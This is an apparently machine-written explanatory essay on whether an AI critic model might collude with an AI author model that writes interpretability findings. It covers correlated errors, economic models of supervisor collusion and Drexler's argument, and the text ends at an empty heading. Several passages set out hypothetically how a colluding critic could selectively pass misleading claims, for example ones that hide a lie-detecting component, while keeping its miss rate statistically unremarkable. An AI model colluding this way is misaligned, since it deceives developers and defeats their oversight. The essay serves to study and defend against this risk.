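# Collusion between a model that writes interpretability findings and a model that reviews them

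## How a second model reviews a mechanism claim written by a first

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how the parts inside a neural network compute its outputs. People used to do nearly all of this work by hand. Language-model agents, which can run code and choose their own next step, now do a share of it by running experiments on a network and writing up what they find. A second language model can then criticise the write-up before a person relies on it, which saves human time. But if developers cannot be sure that either model is honest, the second model might collude with the first by knowingly letting through a claim that misleads the reader.

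### Circuits, heads and interventions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, it spreads a fixed amount of weight over the current and earlier tokens and copies information from the tokens that get the most weight. Researchers say the head "attends" to those tokens. They name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 2.6 is head 6 of layer 2.

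A circuit is the small part of a network that performs one task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimal subgraph of the model's computation that is faithful to the model's behaviour. The paper's main example is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether a proposed circuit is faithful, researchers run the model on this sentence but overwrite everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit alone was enough. The test is demanding because circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

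Most of the evidence about single components comes from two interventions, ablation and activation patching. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with an average value, and measures how much worse the model does. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the component's output with its output on a different sentence. Patching is more informative because the researcher can choose how the second sentence differs. If patching in a head's output from a sentence about Ryan makes the model more likely to answer "Ryan", the output contained information about the name. If the answer shifts in some other way, the output may have contained information only about a position in the sentence.

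### What a mechanism claim asserts

A mechanism claim is a statement, offered with experimental evidence, that a specific part of a network does a specific job. For example, "Head 9.9 copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence" implies that the head behaves this way, that this behaviour affects the model's output, and that both are true over some range of inputs, which the sentence doesn't specify.

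Attention patterns can support the claim that a head attends to a token, but not the claim that the model uses what the head copies from it. The researcher needs ablation or patching to test that. The range of inputs the claim covers needs separate tests, on cases where the claim could fail. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that includes such tests. For each hypothesis about what activates an internal feature, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 closely matched prompts that should not.

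Whether a mechanism claim is correct can depend on which training checkpoint it describes. Tigges and colleagues tracked the attention heads of Pythia-160M, a small open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Head 4.6 began to act as a "name mover", a head that copies the correct name to the output, after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The published circuit for the finished model lists the same head as an induction head, a type that continues repeated patterns. The overall algorithm stayed much the same while the heads that carried it out changed.

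### An agent that writes such claims

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an author model, meaning a language-model agent that runs the experiments and writes the report. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A researcher gives it a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the components that make up the circuit, so the agent only has to work out what each component does, taking them one at a time.

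Its main tools are three standard techniques:

- The logit lens takes a component's output partway through the network and converts it directly into probabilities over the vocabulary, as though the model had to answer at that point.
- Activation patching works as described above. The agent can write its own pairs of sentences for it.
- The attention tool returns the weights that a head gives to each token from a chosen position. It leaves out the artificial token at the start of the text, which tends to soak up attention for no interesting reason.

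A fourth function only lists the tokens with their positions, so that the agent knows where to aim.

The agent starts with logit-lens and attention results for ten of the prompts. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and requests new experiments, stating the purpose of each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output. The instructions require patching and tell the agent to try prompts outside the set it received. When the agent considers one hypothesis settled, it writes a final description of the component's role and summarises the evidence. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. A last step groups the components by function, without running experiments.

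In the published sample run, the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It saw that the head put between 0.81 and 0.87 of its attention on the person who was not giving anything. It proposed five explanations, including a general rule about "the other person" and a crude habit of attending to names early in the sentence. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head identifies human recipients, because ablating the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16 and the head did not respond to companies or planets in place of people. This is a reasonable answer, since human researchers had called the same head a name mover. The write-up also includes the claim that such specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which a reviewer should strike out because nothing in the experiments supports it.

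### How well it did, and why the score is hard to read

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with published human analyses of six circuits.

| Task | What the model must do | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
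| Acronyms | Supply the third letter | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Recall the colour of an object | A larger GPT-2 | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, graded the agent's descriptions. It received one of them together with all the human descriptions for that circuit and had to pick the human description that matched. A match with the right group counted as correct. On this measure the agent was competitive with the human analyses but did not consistently equal them. A simpler system, which received a fixed batch of results and answered in one pass, did about as well.

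That last result is a reason to be suspicious of the score, and when the researchers looked for explanations, one they found was memory. Asked about the IOI circuit without being given any experiments, Claude listed the heads and their published roles. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit, but with mistakes, such as including head 7.6 among the heads that suppress the subject's name when it is not on the published list. This recall was not visible in the agent's ordinary work. Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's vocabulary.

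The agent could also have guessed the published answer. Claude consistently denied knowing the entity-tracking circuit, yet from a single example prompt it often sketched an algorithm close to the published one. The task is to find out what is in a box, and there are only so many ways to do that. To see how far the agent relied on its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled values into the experimental results for the IOI task. Accuracy held up under moderate scrambling and fell sharply once more than about 70% of the signal was noise, so the agent was not merely reciting. The stable accuracy under moderate scrambling is harder to interpret, because the agent could have been reading noisy data well or filling the gaps from memory.

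They also tried a measure that doesn't rely on a human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On this measure, the published groupings scored better than the agent's average grouping in all five circuits where they tried it, and the agent's scored better than random ones. The measure can compare groupings, but it doesn't check the description of what a group does.

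### Head 2.6

The remaining pitfall was the human labels themselves. For example, Haklay and colleagues report that earlier work by Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one and copies its content forward. In the circuit, that copy lets later heads detect that a name has occurred before. Such heads are common. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a 2025 paper, found heads that look one token back in every training run it examined of the smaller Pythia-14M.

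The agent's experiments on head 2.6 did not consistently show the pattern, so the researchers ran a broader check on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The 42% figure gives the label some support, because a passage usually has many earlier tokens and a head with no preference would give the previous one the most weight far less often. The two groups may also have measured different things. Tigges and colleagues score heads of this type by their average weight on the previous token, whereas the 42% counts how often that token got the most weight. A head can have a fairly high average even if another token usually gets the most weight. But someone who reads "head 2.6 is a previous-token head" will expect it to attend to the previous token nearly always, and on ordinary text it gives another token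 the most weight more often than not.

Now suppose an author model had written the claim. It tests the head on 20 sentences from one template, in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other a present. It finds strong attention to the previous token in each sentence, and a patching experiment confirms that the head matters for the answer. It reports these results accurately and concludes that head 2.6 is a previous-token head. But the head does something else on most ordinary text, and the report doesn't mention this, so a developer who then wants to know what else would break if she removed the head gets a wrong answer. The claim is misleading, meaning that it would give its human reader a false belief about the network, whether or not each sentence in it is true.

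Nobody has suggested that the original label was dishonest. Studying a circuit on the prompts of its own task is normal practice, and Tigges and colleagues used 70 IOI sentences because larger sets didn't give significantly better results. The entity-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. Its published analysis puts 40 heads in a group that is supposed to fetch the right object. Haklay and colleagues found that, across 500 examples, head 15.5 attended most to the right object 90% of the time and head 14.13 only 2% of the time.

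A grader that compares the agent's work with the literature would mark it down for doubting the label on head 2.6 and give full credit to an agent that repeated the label.

### Where the critic enters

A critic model is the second language model, which reads the author model's report and passes or rejects its claims. Unlike the GPT-5 grader, which is suited to benchmarks where people have already worked out the roles, the critic has no answer key. It reviews new claims and has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

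The author model finishes its experiments and writes the report. The critic reads it, raises objections and gives a verdict on each claim. A rejected claim is discarded or returned to the author model. Claims that pass go to a person, who may use them to decide whether a network is safe to deploy or which part of it to edit. That person will probably not repeat the work, so the critic's verdict may be the last check on those claims.

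Reviewers differ in how much of the first model's work they can see. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers that read only the final report, reviewers that also saw the code and data but could not run anything, and reviewers that could rerun the experiments. This last approach, execution-grounded review, agreed with human experts far more often than the other two. A reviewer might also get the first model's working log. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system keeps all prompts, scores and intervention results, so a reviewer can see which hypotheses the agent dropped and why.

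A log is more useful to a reviewer than a polished report, but it shows only the experiments that the author model chose to request. In the set-up of Haklay and colleagues, a separate program runs those experiments, so the author model cannot easily put an invented result in the log. If the log for head 2.6 covered only 20 template sentences, a critic would find 20 genuine results and would have to think of the missing sentences in order to object. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. A report on head 2.6 with no results on ordinary text would fail that test, however accurate its figures were.

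Developers want a model to review claims mainly because people are slow. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts who worked through the same checks as the reviewing agent needed an average of 2.2 hours per research output, which comes to 66 hours for the study's 30 outputs. Author models can produce claims much faster than people can check them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran one of their tests on 1,600 internal features. A person would need more than six working weeks to spend ten minutes on each feature, and ten minutes is not enough to run a fresh experiment.

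Existing systems treat passing a wrong claim as worse than rejecting a correct one. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, have two language models score each explanation and keep the lower score, because they consider crediting an incorrect mechanism more harmful than undervaluing an incomplete one. Bai and colleagues run their reviewer three times and record a pass only if all three runs agree. Both rules help when reviewers err independently, but they help much less when all reviewers make the same mistake or have the same reason to approve a claim.

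### Trust, and three reasons for a wrong pass

Whether a reviewer might have such a reason depends on the model. An untrusted model is capable enough that its developers cannot rule out that it would deliberately deceive them. A trusted model is one that its developers are confident would not, and it is usually weaker. These terms describe what developers can know about a model, so an untrusted model may still be honest.

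Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want models to explain themselves to people in conversation. They concede that this depends on the model's cooperation and may be the wrong tool if the model deceives successfully. For high-stakes uses, they would rather inspect the network's internals directly. That advice is sound, but it is less reassuring when one language model does the inspecting and another checks its work.

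From here on, collusion means that the critic knowingly passes a claim it judges misleading, either to benefit the author or to serve a goal they share. The definition is deliberately narrow because a critic can pass a bad claim for other reasons, and the claim about head 2.6 could get through in three different ways.

The critic may lack the ability to catch the error. It reads that 20 sentences all gave good results, and either doesn't think to test ordinary text or tries to and writes code that fails. In Khan and colleagues' tests of agents that explain circuits, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest checks, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures came from incomplete plans for testing a hypothesis, broken code, and hypotheses that the agent never resolved. Those agents were authors, but a critic needs the same skills to test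 a claim itself. Critics should get better at this as models improve, and developers can estimate their ability by planting known errors in reports and counting how many the critic finds.

A capable critic may also share the author's blind spot, so that both miss the same error without intending to. Suppose both models have read the published analysis of Pythia-160M. The author expects a previous-token head at 2.6 and stops testing when it finds one, and the critic finds the conclusion plausible because it is familiar. Such overlap can occur even between models from competing companies, since Claude and GPT-5 had both memorised the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. A more capable critic would not necessarily help, since it may have memorised more of the same literature.

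In the third case, the critic recognizes that the template sentences are a poor guide to ordinary text and concludes that the developer will form a false belief, but it passes the claim anyway. Better tools and a wider education will not help here, because the critic already has the knowledge they would provide.

All three produce the same verdict on the same report, and the developer sees only the verdict. The boundaries between them are also somewhat blurred, since a critic might half suspect a problem and not run the decisive experiment. Under the definition above, that is collusion only if the critic had already judged the claim misleading, which can be settled only with evidence of what the critic had concluded when it gave its verdict.

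## The case for assuming that the critic may collude

A critic's verdict alone does not show whether the critic colluded or made an honest mistake, so people who take the worst-case view argue that a developer should plan for collusion until she has evidence against it. They reason that a critic as capable as an untrusted author must also count as untrusted. They need not believe that any critic colludes today.

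In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) describe a concern raised by earlier researchers that several AI agents with aims their developers did not intend might deliberately coordinate to escape monitoring. For example, a monitor might not report a harmful action because it infers that another copy of itself took the action and that the situation is not a test. Khullar and colleagues studied a milder problem, the tendency of models to judge their own work leniently, and they think it is unlikely to have the same causes as collusion.

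The concern applies directly to interpretability because both models may have a stake in the findings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes agents that look inside a network to detect deceptive behaviour. Suppose such an agent studies an older version of itself and finds a component that becomes active when the network gives an answer that it represents internally as false. An accurate report would help developers build a lie detector, which might also work on the author and the critic. If the author instead wrote that the component responds to unusual wording, the developers would look elsewhere for signs of lying. A critic that runs on the same weights as the author could have the same reason to prefer the false account.

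### Four premises

The argument needs four things to hold together:

1. Motive: the critic prefers an outcome that the misleading claim would help bring about.
2. Recognition: the critic realises that the claim is misleading, that passing it would serve that outcome, and that the review is real.
3. Coordination: the author and the critic act on the same plan without an open agreement.
4. Low risk: the critic expects to get away with it.

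The premise that the models have a motive to collude has the least evidence. Two copies of a model share their weights, so if training gave one of them a lasting aim, it gave the other the same one. But training may not have produced any such aim, and a prompt that tells the critic to find faults gives it a task that conflicts with the author's. It is also hard to see what a model would gain from most false claims about mechanisms, such as a wrong label on head 2.6 of Pythia-160M. A motive is most plausible for a small group of claims about how networks hide information and how developers might detect it, which are also the claims for which a developer most needs an honest critic.

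A critic that cannot see why 20 template sentences are poor evidence cannot knowingly pass a claim that rests on them, so the weakest critics cannot collude. As critics get better at catching errors, they also become more able to choose which ones to let through. To collude, a critic may also need to work out whose claim it is reading. Removing the author's name might not prevent this, since Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 recognised text it had written. It is harder for the critic to tell whether a review is real, because the developer can make a test report look like an ordinary one.

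To collude, the critic only has to leave out an objection to a misleading claim that the author model has produced. A hidden signal in the report would help the critic tell a deliberate falsehood from an honest mistake. A critic that shared the author model's aims might not need a signal, because it could judge this from whether the claim would serve those aims if believed.

A colluding critic is unlikely to be discovered if it is selective. Suppose an honest critic misses 20% of the wrong claims it reads, so that it passes 200 out of 1,000. A colluding critic of equal skill reviews 990 of them honestly, passing 198, and deliberately passes the 10 it is colluding to protect. It passes 208 in total, a miss rate of 20.8%. That difference is well within chance, so the developer would see nothing unusual, even though the critic had passed all 10 of the claims she most needed it to catch.

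That arithmetic supports the worst-case view more strongly than any evidence about models' goals. Wrongly assuming collusion leads the developer to run unnecessary checks, which is less harmful than wrongly assuming honesty. In that case her errors fall on the most important claims, and her usual statistics do not reveal them. But if she completely distrusted every finding the critic passed, she would have to redo all the work and would gain nothing from the critic. She needs some way to judge how much checking is enough.

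### Why these reports are hard to check

A critic can more easily believe that collusion is low-risk when it reviews an interpretability report than when it reviews many other things that models write. When Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the correctness of computer code, they could compare the ratings with whether the code passed its tests. A new claim about a mechanism has no such tests, and accepting a false one causes no immediate failure. The developer may learn that the claim was wrong only when she edits the network and gets an unexpected result, and by then she may have no reason to connect that result with one verdict among thousands.

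Few people could catch the error sooner, because most readers of a report cannot run patching experiments on the network themselves, and those who can seldom have the time.

The author also chooses which experiments to run, so it could mislead by trying sentence templates until its preferred label held on one, and then building the report around that template.

Even well-chosen evidence often fits several accounts. Suppose every test sentence begins with the same word order as "When John and Mary went to the store", with the recipient named second. A head that attends to the recipient will then behave the same as a head that attends to the fourth word, since "Mary" is both. Only a sentence with a different word order can separate the two accounts. Better tools for reading a network's internals may eventually help, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that current ones, such as activation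 oracles (models that answer questions about another model's internal activity), have not clearly improved the work of interpretability agents.

If someone later runs the missing sentence, a colluding critic's verdict will look like an ordinary oversight, because an honest reviewer could easily have found the recipient account more plausible. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that language models can get an overseeing model to accept misleading explanations of a network, although an overseer that has been fooled is not colluding.

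### A supervisor with a reason to keep quiet

Economists have long studied a similar problem inside firms. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation in which an agent does the work, a supervisor observes the agent, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. In the paper's running example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many faulty parts he found. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. In a review of mechanism claims, the author model is the worker, the critic is the engineer and the developer is the owner.

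If the owner can see every payment, she can get the truth cheaply. She pays the engineer a fixed wage, so he has no reason to lie, and she bases the worker's pay on the engineer's count. But if payments can be hidden, the worker can offer the engineer part of what he would save from a good report. The engineer earns the same wage whatever he reports, so even a small bribe is enough. In Tirole's example, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

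The result is so extreme because the owner has no other information about quality. Tirole points out that if she can observe something related to quality, she can give the engineer a reason to be strict by tying his pay to it. A customer complaint six months later might be enough.

A simple inequality, which leaves out much of Tirole's model, captures the supervisor's choice. Let g be what he gains by passing bad work, w the reward for reporting it, d the probability that someone later discovers the cover-up, and L the penalty if they do. A supervisor who cares only about his average payoff will pass the bad work if

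g > w + dL

Suppose the worker's favours are worth $500 to the engineer. The owner pays the engineer $200 for each bad batch he reports, the penalty for a cover-up is $2,000, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Reporting a bad batch is then worth 200 + 0.10 × 2,000 = $400 to him, less than the favours, so he keeps quiet. If the owner checks more often and the chance of discovery rises to 20%, reporting is worth $600 and he reports the batch. He starts to report once the chance exceeds 15%. The owner could also have kept the chance at 10% and raised the reward above $300.

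However, the owner should not treat the $500 as fixed. If a bad report would cost the worker $800, he can offer up to $800, so the owner has to compare w + dL with the worker's full loss. In this example, the chance of discovery would have to be above 30%.

Tirole also found that, in practice, the hidden payments are mostly not money. He cites studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier of two French state organisations, in which foremen usually took their workers' side and got a calmer workshop in return. Defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Everyone can see the appointment, but nobody can prove that it was a reward, because the contractor can claim that he wanted the civil servant's talent. Similarly, when a critic wrongly passes a claim about a mechanism, it is hard to prove that the critic colluded.

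Later work suggests that the harm from possible collusion depends heavily on the kind of report the supervisor makes. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the report consists of "hard" information, which in this literature usually means evidence that the supervisor can hide but cannot forge. A critic's bare "pass" on a mechanism claim is soft information. Including an experiment that anyone can repeat brings it closer to hard information, though even a genuine experiment can be the wrong test of the claim.

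The supervisor may also agree not to monitor. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes agreements to misreport what the supervisor found from agreements to stop monitoring in return for a payment. It finds that the principal can ignore agreements to stop monitoring if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A critic that avoids the decisive experiment so as not to learn the result comes close to this second kind of collusion, and the developer is no better off than if the critic had lied.

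### Where the analogy fails

A critic model earns no wage and has no savings, so the author cannot pay it in the ordinary sense. In the usual set-up, it also starts each review with no memory of the last one, so it could not collect on a promise. For such a critic, g has to come from the outcome itself, which means the critic must in some sense prefer that the developer believe the claim. This makes bribery less of a worry than it is in a firm, but the developer also loses a defence that a firm's owner has, which is to look for suspicious payments.

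Rewards and penalties also work differently for a model than for an employee. Rewarding a critic during training alters the weights that produce its later verdicts, and the critic need not weigh up the reward as an employee would. If passing misleading claims earns more reward on average than rejecting them, training will push the critic towards passing them without any calculation on its part. The penalty might be retraining or withdrawal from use, but a model may not treat either as a loss. If it doesn't, the loss L is zero, and a higher chance of discovery gives the critic no reason to be honest, although the additional checks would still catch some bad claims. If g is larger than w + L, even certain discovery would not deter the critic.

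Deterrence depends on the critic's own estimate of the chance of discovery. A developer who quietly doubles her checks may catch more errors, but this doesn't change the critic's incentives unless the critic has information about the extra checks or has learned about them in training.

So the inequality is more useful for listing what a developer can change than for predicting what a critic will do. The developer can raise d by checking some of the claims that the critic has passed, but she knows much less about g.

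### Reviewers who have never met

Tirole thought that supervisors and agents honour their hidden bargains mainly because they will meet again. He saw this as a reason for organisations to rotate supervisors and hire outside consultants. Anonymous peer review has the same advantage in his account, because the referee and author deal with each other only once.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes academic reviewers who collude with strangers. Large computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and strangers now use public social platforms to offer to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Earlier research on collusion in peer review mostly assumed that the colluders were colleagues who already trusted one another. Xing and Brian ask how collusion could form without that trust.

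Under their model, collusion should not form in a single round. Suppose that a reviewer, Ana, has been assigned her partner Ben's paper. She wants a good review of her own paper, but that depends on what Ben writes. Favoring his paper would take effort and carry some risk of punishment, and it would not help hers. She is therefore better off reviewing honestly, whatever Ben does and however much she wants her paper accepted. Ben can work this out, so he has no reason to bid on her paper, and neither of them has a reason to reveal which paper is theirs.

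Repeated play can rescue it. Conferences recur every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and the online group remembers who kept a promise. Let b be the value of one inflated review to the author who receives it, c the cost of writing one (including the expected punishment), k the cost of using up a bid, and a the chance that a bid leads to the hoped-for assignment. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a reviewer gives to the next round compared with this one. It falls if the partnership may not last. If cheating ends the partnership for good, cooperation can survive when

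δ ≥ (c + k/a) / b

A reviewer who cooperates earns ab − ac − k in every round. One who cheats saves ac + k now but loses the partner's help, worth ab a round, from the next round on. If c is 40% of b and the bidding term k/a adds another 10%, δ must be at least 0.5 to sustain collusion. If a language model writes most of the review and c falls to 8% of b, 0.18 is enough. In Xing and Brian's simulation of 20,000 reviewers, reducing the effort of an inflated review from 40% to 8% of its value raised the share who could sustain collusion from 68.2% to 91.9%.

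In this model, collusion stops being worthwhile only when inflated reviews are discovered often enough. A better detector that remains below that threshold leaves the incentive in place. The best detector in the simulation had an F1 score of only 0.322, where 1 means that it finds every colluder and accuses nobody else. With 5% of reviewers colluding, the most effective strategy pushed 70 honest papers out of a simulated conference with 6,000 submissions. The average quality of accepted papers barely changed, because the swaps happened among papers near the acceptance line that were almost equal in quality, so this average would not have revealed the collusion. A rise in a miss rate from 20% to 20.8% is similarly hard to notice.

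These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of real conferences. No conference publishes its bids, so Xing and Brian had to assume a range of values for the benefit of a good review, the size of the penalties and how long partnerships last. The point about single encounters does not depend on those values, and it carries over best to models. A critic without memory cannot build a reputation or punish an author that failed to return a favour. If both models also treat the other's choice as independent of their own, an exchange of favours between them should collapse as it does between strangers. Shared memory files or a common log of past verdicts could turn their encounters back into a repeated game, which is a reason to be careful about what a critic can read from earlier reviews.

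Xing and Brian's favourite defence, randomised assignment, limits the chance that any particular reviewer gets a particular paper. This reduces the benefit of collusion. It also makes it hard for colluders to enforce their agreement, because they can't distinguish a partner who never bid on a paper from one who bid and was unlucky. A developer could similarly draw the critic for each claim at random from several models and hide the critic's identity from the author. That would weaken an exchange of favours, but it would do little against critics that were all inclined to pass the claim anyway.

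### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, who has researched AI at the University of Oxford, argued in 2022 against the view that several highly capable systems "would inevitably collude and act as one". He had made the argument in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, and he reprinted that version in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In his view, collusion depends on conditions, most of which the designer controls. The last column of the table below applies his conditions to a single author and critic.

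| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | One author, one critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| One system refuses | Collusion still works | Collusion fails | It fails if the critic refuses |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Often the same weights |
| Communication | Free | Limited channels | The report, perhaps a log |
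| Decisions | Repeated and observable | Single, hard to observe | Usually separate reviews without memory |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Not shared | Both may know that a model reviews reports |

Drexler thinks developers will have ordinary reasons to want most of the conditions that disrupt collusion. Several different systems give better answers than one, and critics with different roles find more mistakes. Any one of those critics might expose a deception. He also says the argument does not rely on keeping the systems less intelligent.

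A common objection is that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all gained from it, perhaps one that no human designer had thought of. In the stranger model, a shared gain is not enough, since two reviewers can both want an arrangement and still be unable to keep it. But the objection is stronger for a pair than for a large group. Some people who accept Drexler's argument about large and varied groups still expect two unconstrained systems to collude as their capabilities grow. An author and a critic are a pair unless the developer adds more critics.

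Adding critics reduces the risk of collusion only if they don't always decide alike. Suppose that a claim must get past five critics, each of which has a 50% chance of colluding on it. If they decide independently, all five will collude about 3% of the time. If they are five copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 50%, so the four extra critics add no protection against collusion.

### Copies need no bargain

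The main reply to Drexler is that an author and a critic with the same aim can collude without bribes, promises or reputations. This is narrower than the claim that capable systems always collude. Bribes, promises and reputations solve a problem that arises when the parties want different things. If both want developers to overlook a component that reveals deception, the author writes the false account and the critic approves it, and neither has to trust the other to return a favour.

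Copies might cooperate even when each cares only about its own success. The argument against collusion between Ana and Ben assumed that Ana could infer nothing about Ben's choice from her own. But two copies with similar prompts will often make the same choice, because the same weights produce both. Suppose that they match with probability r and that each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Covering for the other copy is then worth rb − c on average, and honesty is worth (1 − r)b, since an honest copy gains only if the other covers for it. Covering is therefore the better choice when r > (1 + c/b)/2. If c is 40% of b, the copies need to match more than 70% of the time. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one copy's verdict does not cause the other's. Whether language models would follow it is an open question, but copies with a shared aim would not need it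 to collude.

The reply is compatible with Drexler's argument, since he lists similarity among the conditions that help collusion. But a developer who wants to rely on his argument should count all copies of a model as one reviewer and find others that differ from it. These may be hard to find, because few models are good enough to review a mechanism claim, and those few were trained on much of the same text. A weaker, trusted model is less likely to have a motive to collude, but it might not notice anything wrong with 20 template sentences.

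## The case that shared blind spots matter more than collusion

Collusion requires a motive, recognition, coordination and a low risk of discovery, while a shared blind spot requires only that two models have learned the same wrong thing. People who think blind spots are the bigger problem therefore expect that most of the misleading claims a critic passes will get through because the critic wrongly judges them to be correct. They also expect that a developer who looks only for intent to collude will leave the more common problem unfixed. They can accept that some future critic might collude. Their case is also supported by measurements, which the worst-case view mostly lacks, but these come from quiz questions, text classification and code rather than claims about mechanisms.

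### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

If models made errors independently, a critic would catch many of the author's errors simply by reaching a different answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors are independent across more than 350 models. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

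On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, and there the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, to people as well as to models. Part of the 60% therefore reflects how people wrote the questions. The problem remains for a developer, because a plausible but wrong claim about an attention head is the kind that both author and critic will accept.

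Kim and colleagues also asked which pairs of models matched most. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Their regression predicts a match rate of about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

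When one model reviews another's work, the errors they share lead the critic to pass wrong answers. Suppose the critic works out each answer for itself and is wrong on 40% of the questions the author got wrong. If its wrong answers match the author's a third of the time, it passes 13% of the author's mistakes. If they match 60% of the time, it passes 24%. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, and found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often overrating those from their own company the most.

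### CAPA, a measure of similarity in mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about whether they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

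A model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, it equals

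a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

The second term assumes that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 72% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 8%, they agree on 80%, and their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

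Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once as free text, and calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine models, including some of the 39, then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, a situation close to a critic's. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation could arise because better models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

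They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. The result is a correlation. A causal test would require making a model less similar to others without also making it worse, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to do that.

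If the trend continues, better critics will find more errors, but the errors they miss will increasingly be ones the author cannot detect either.

### Nine judges, about two votes

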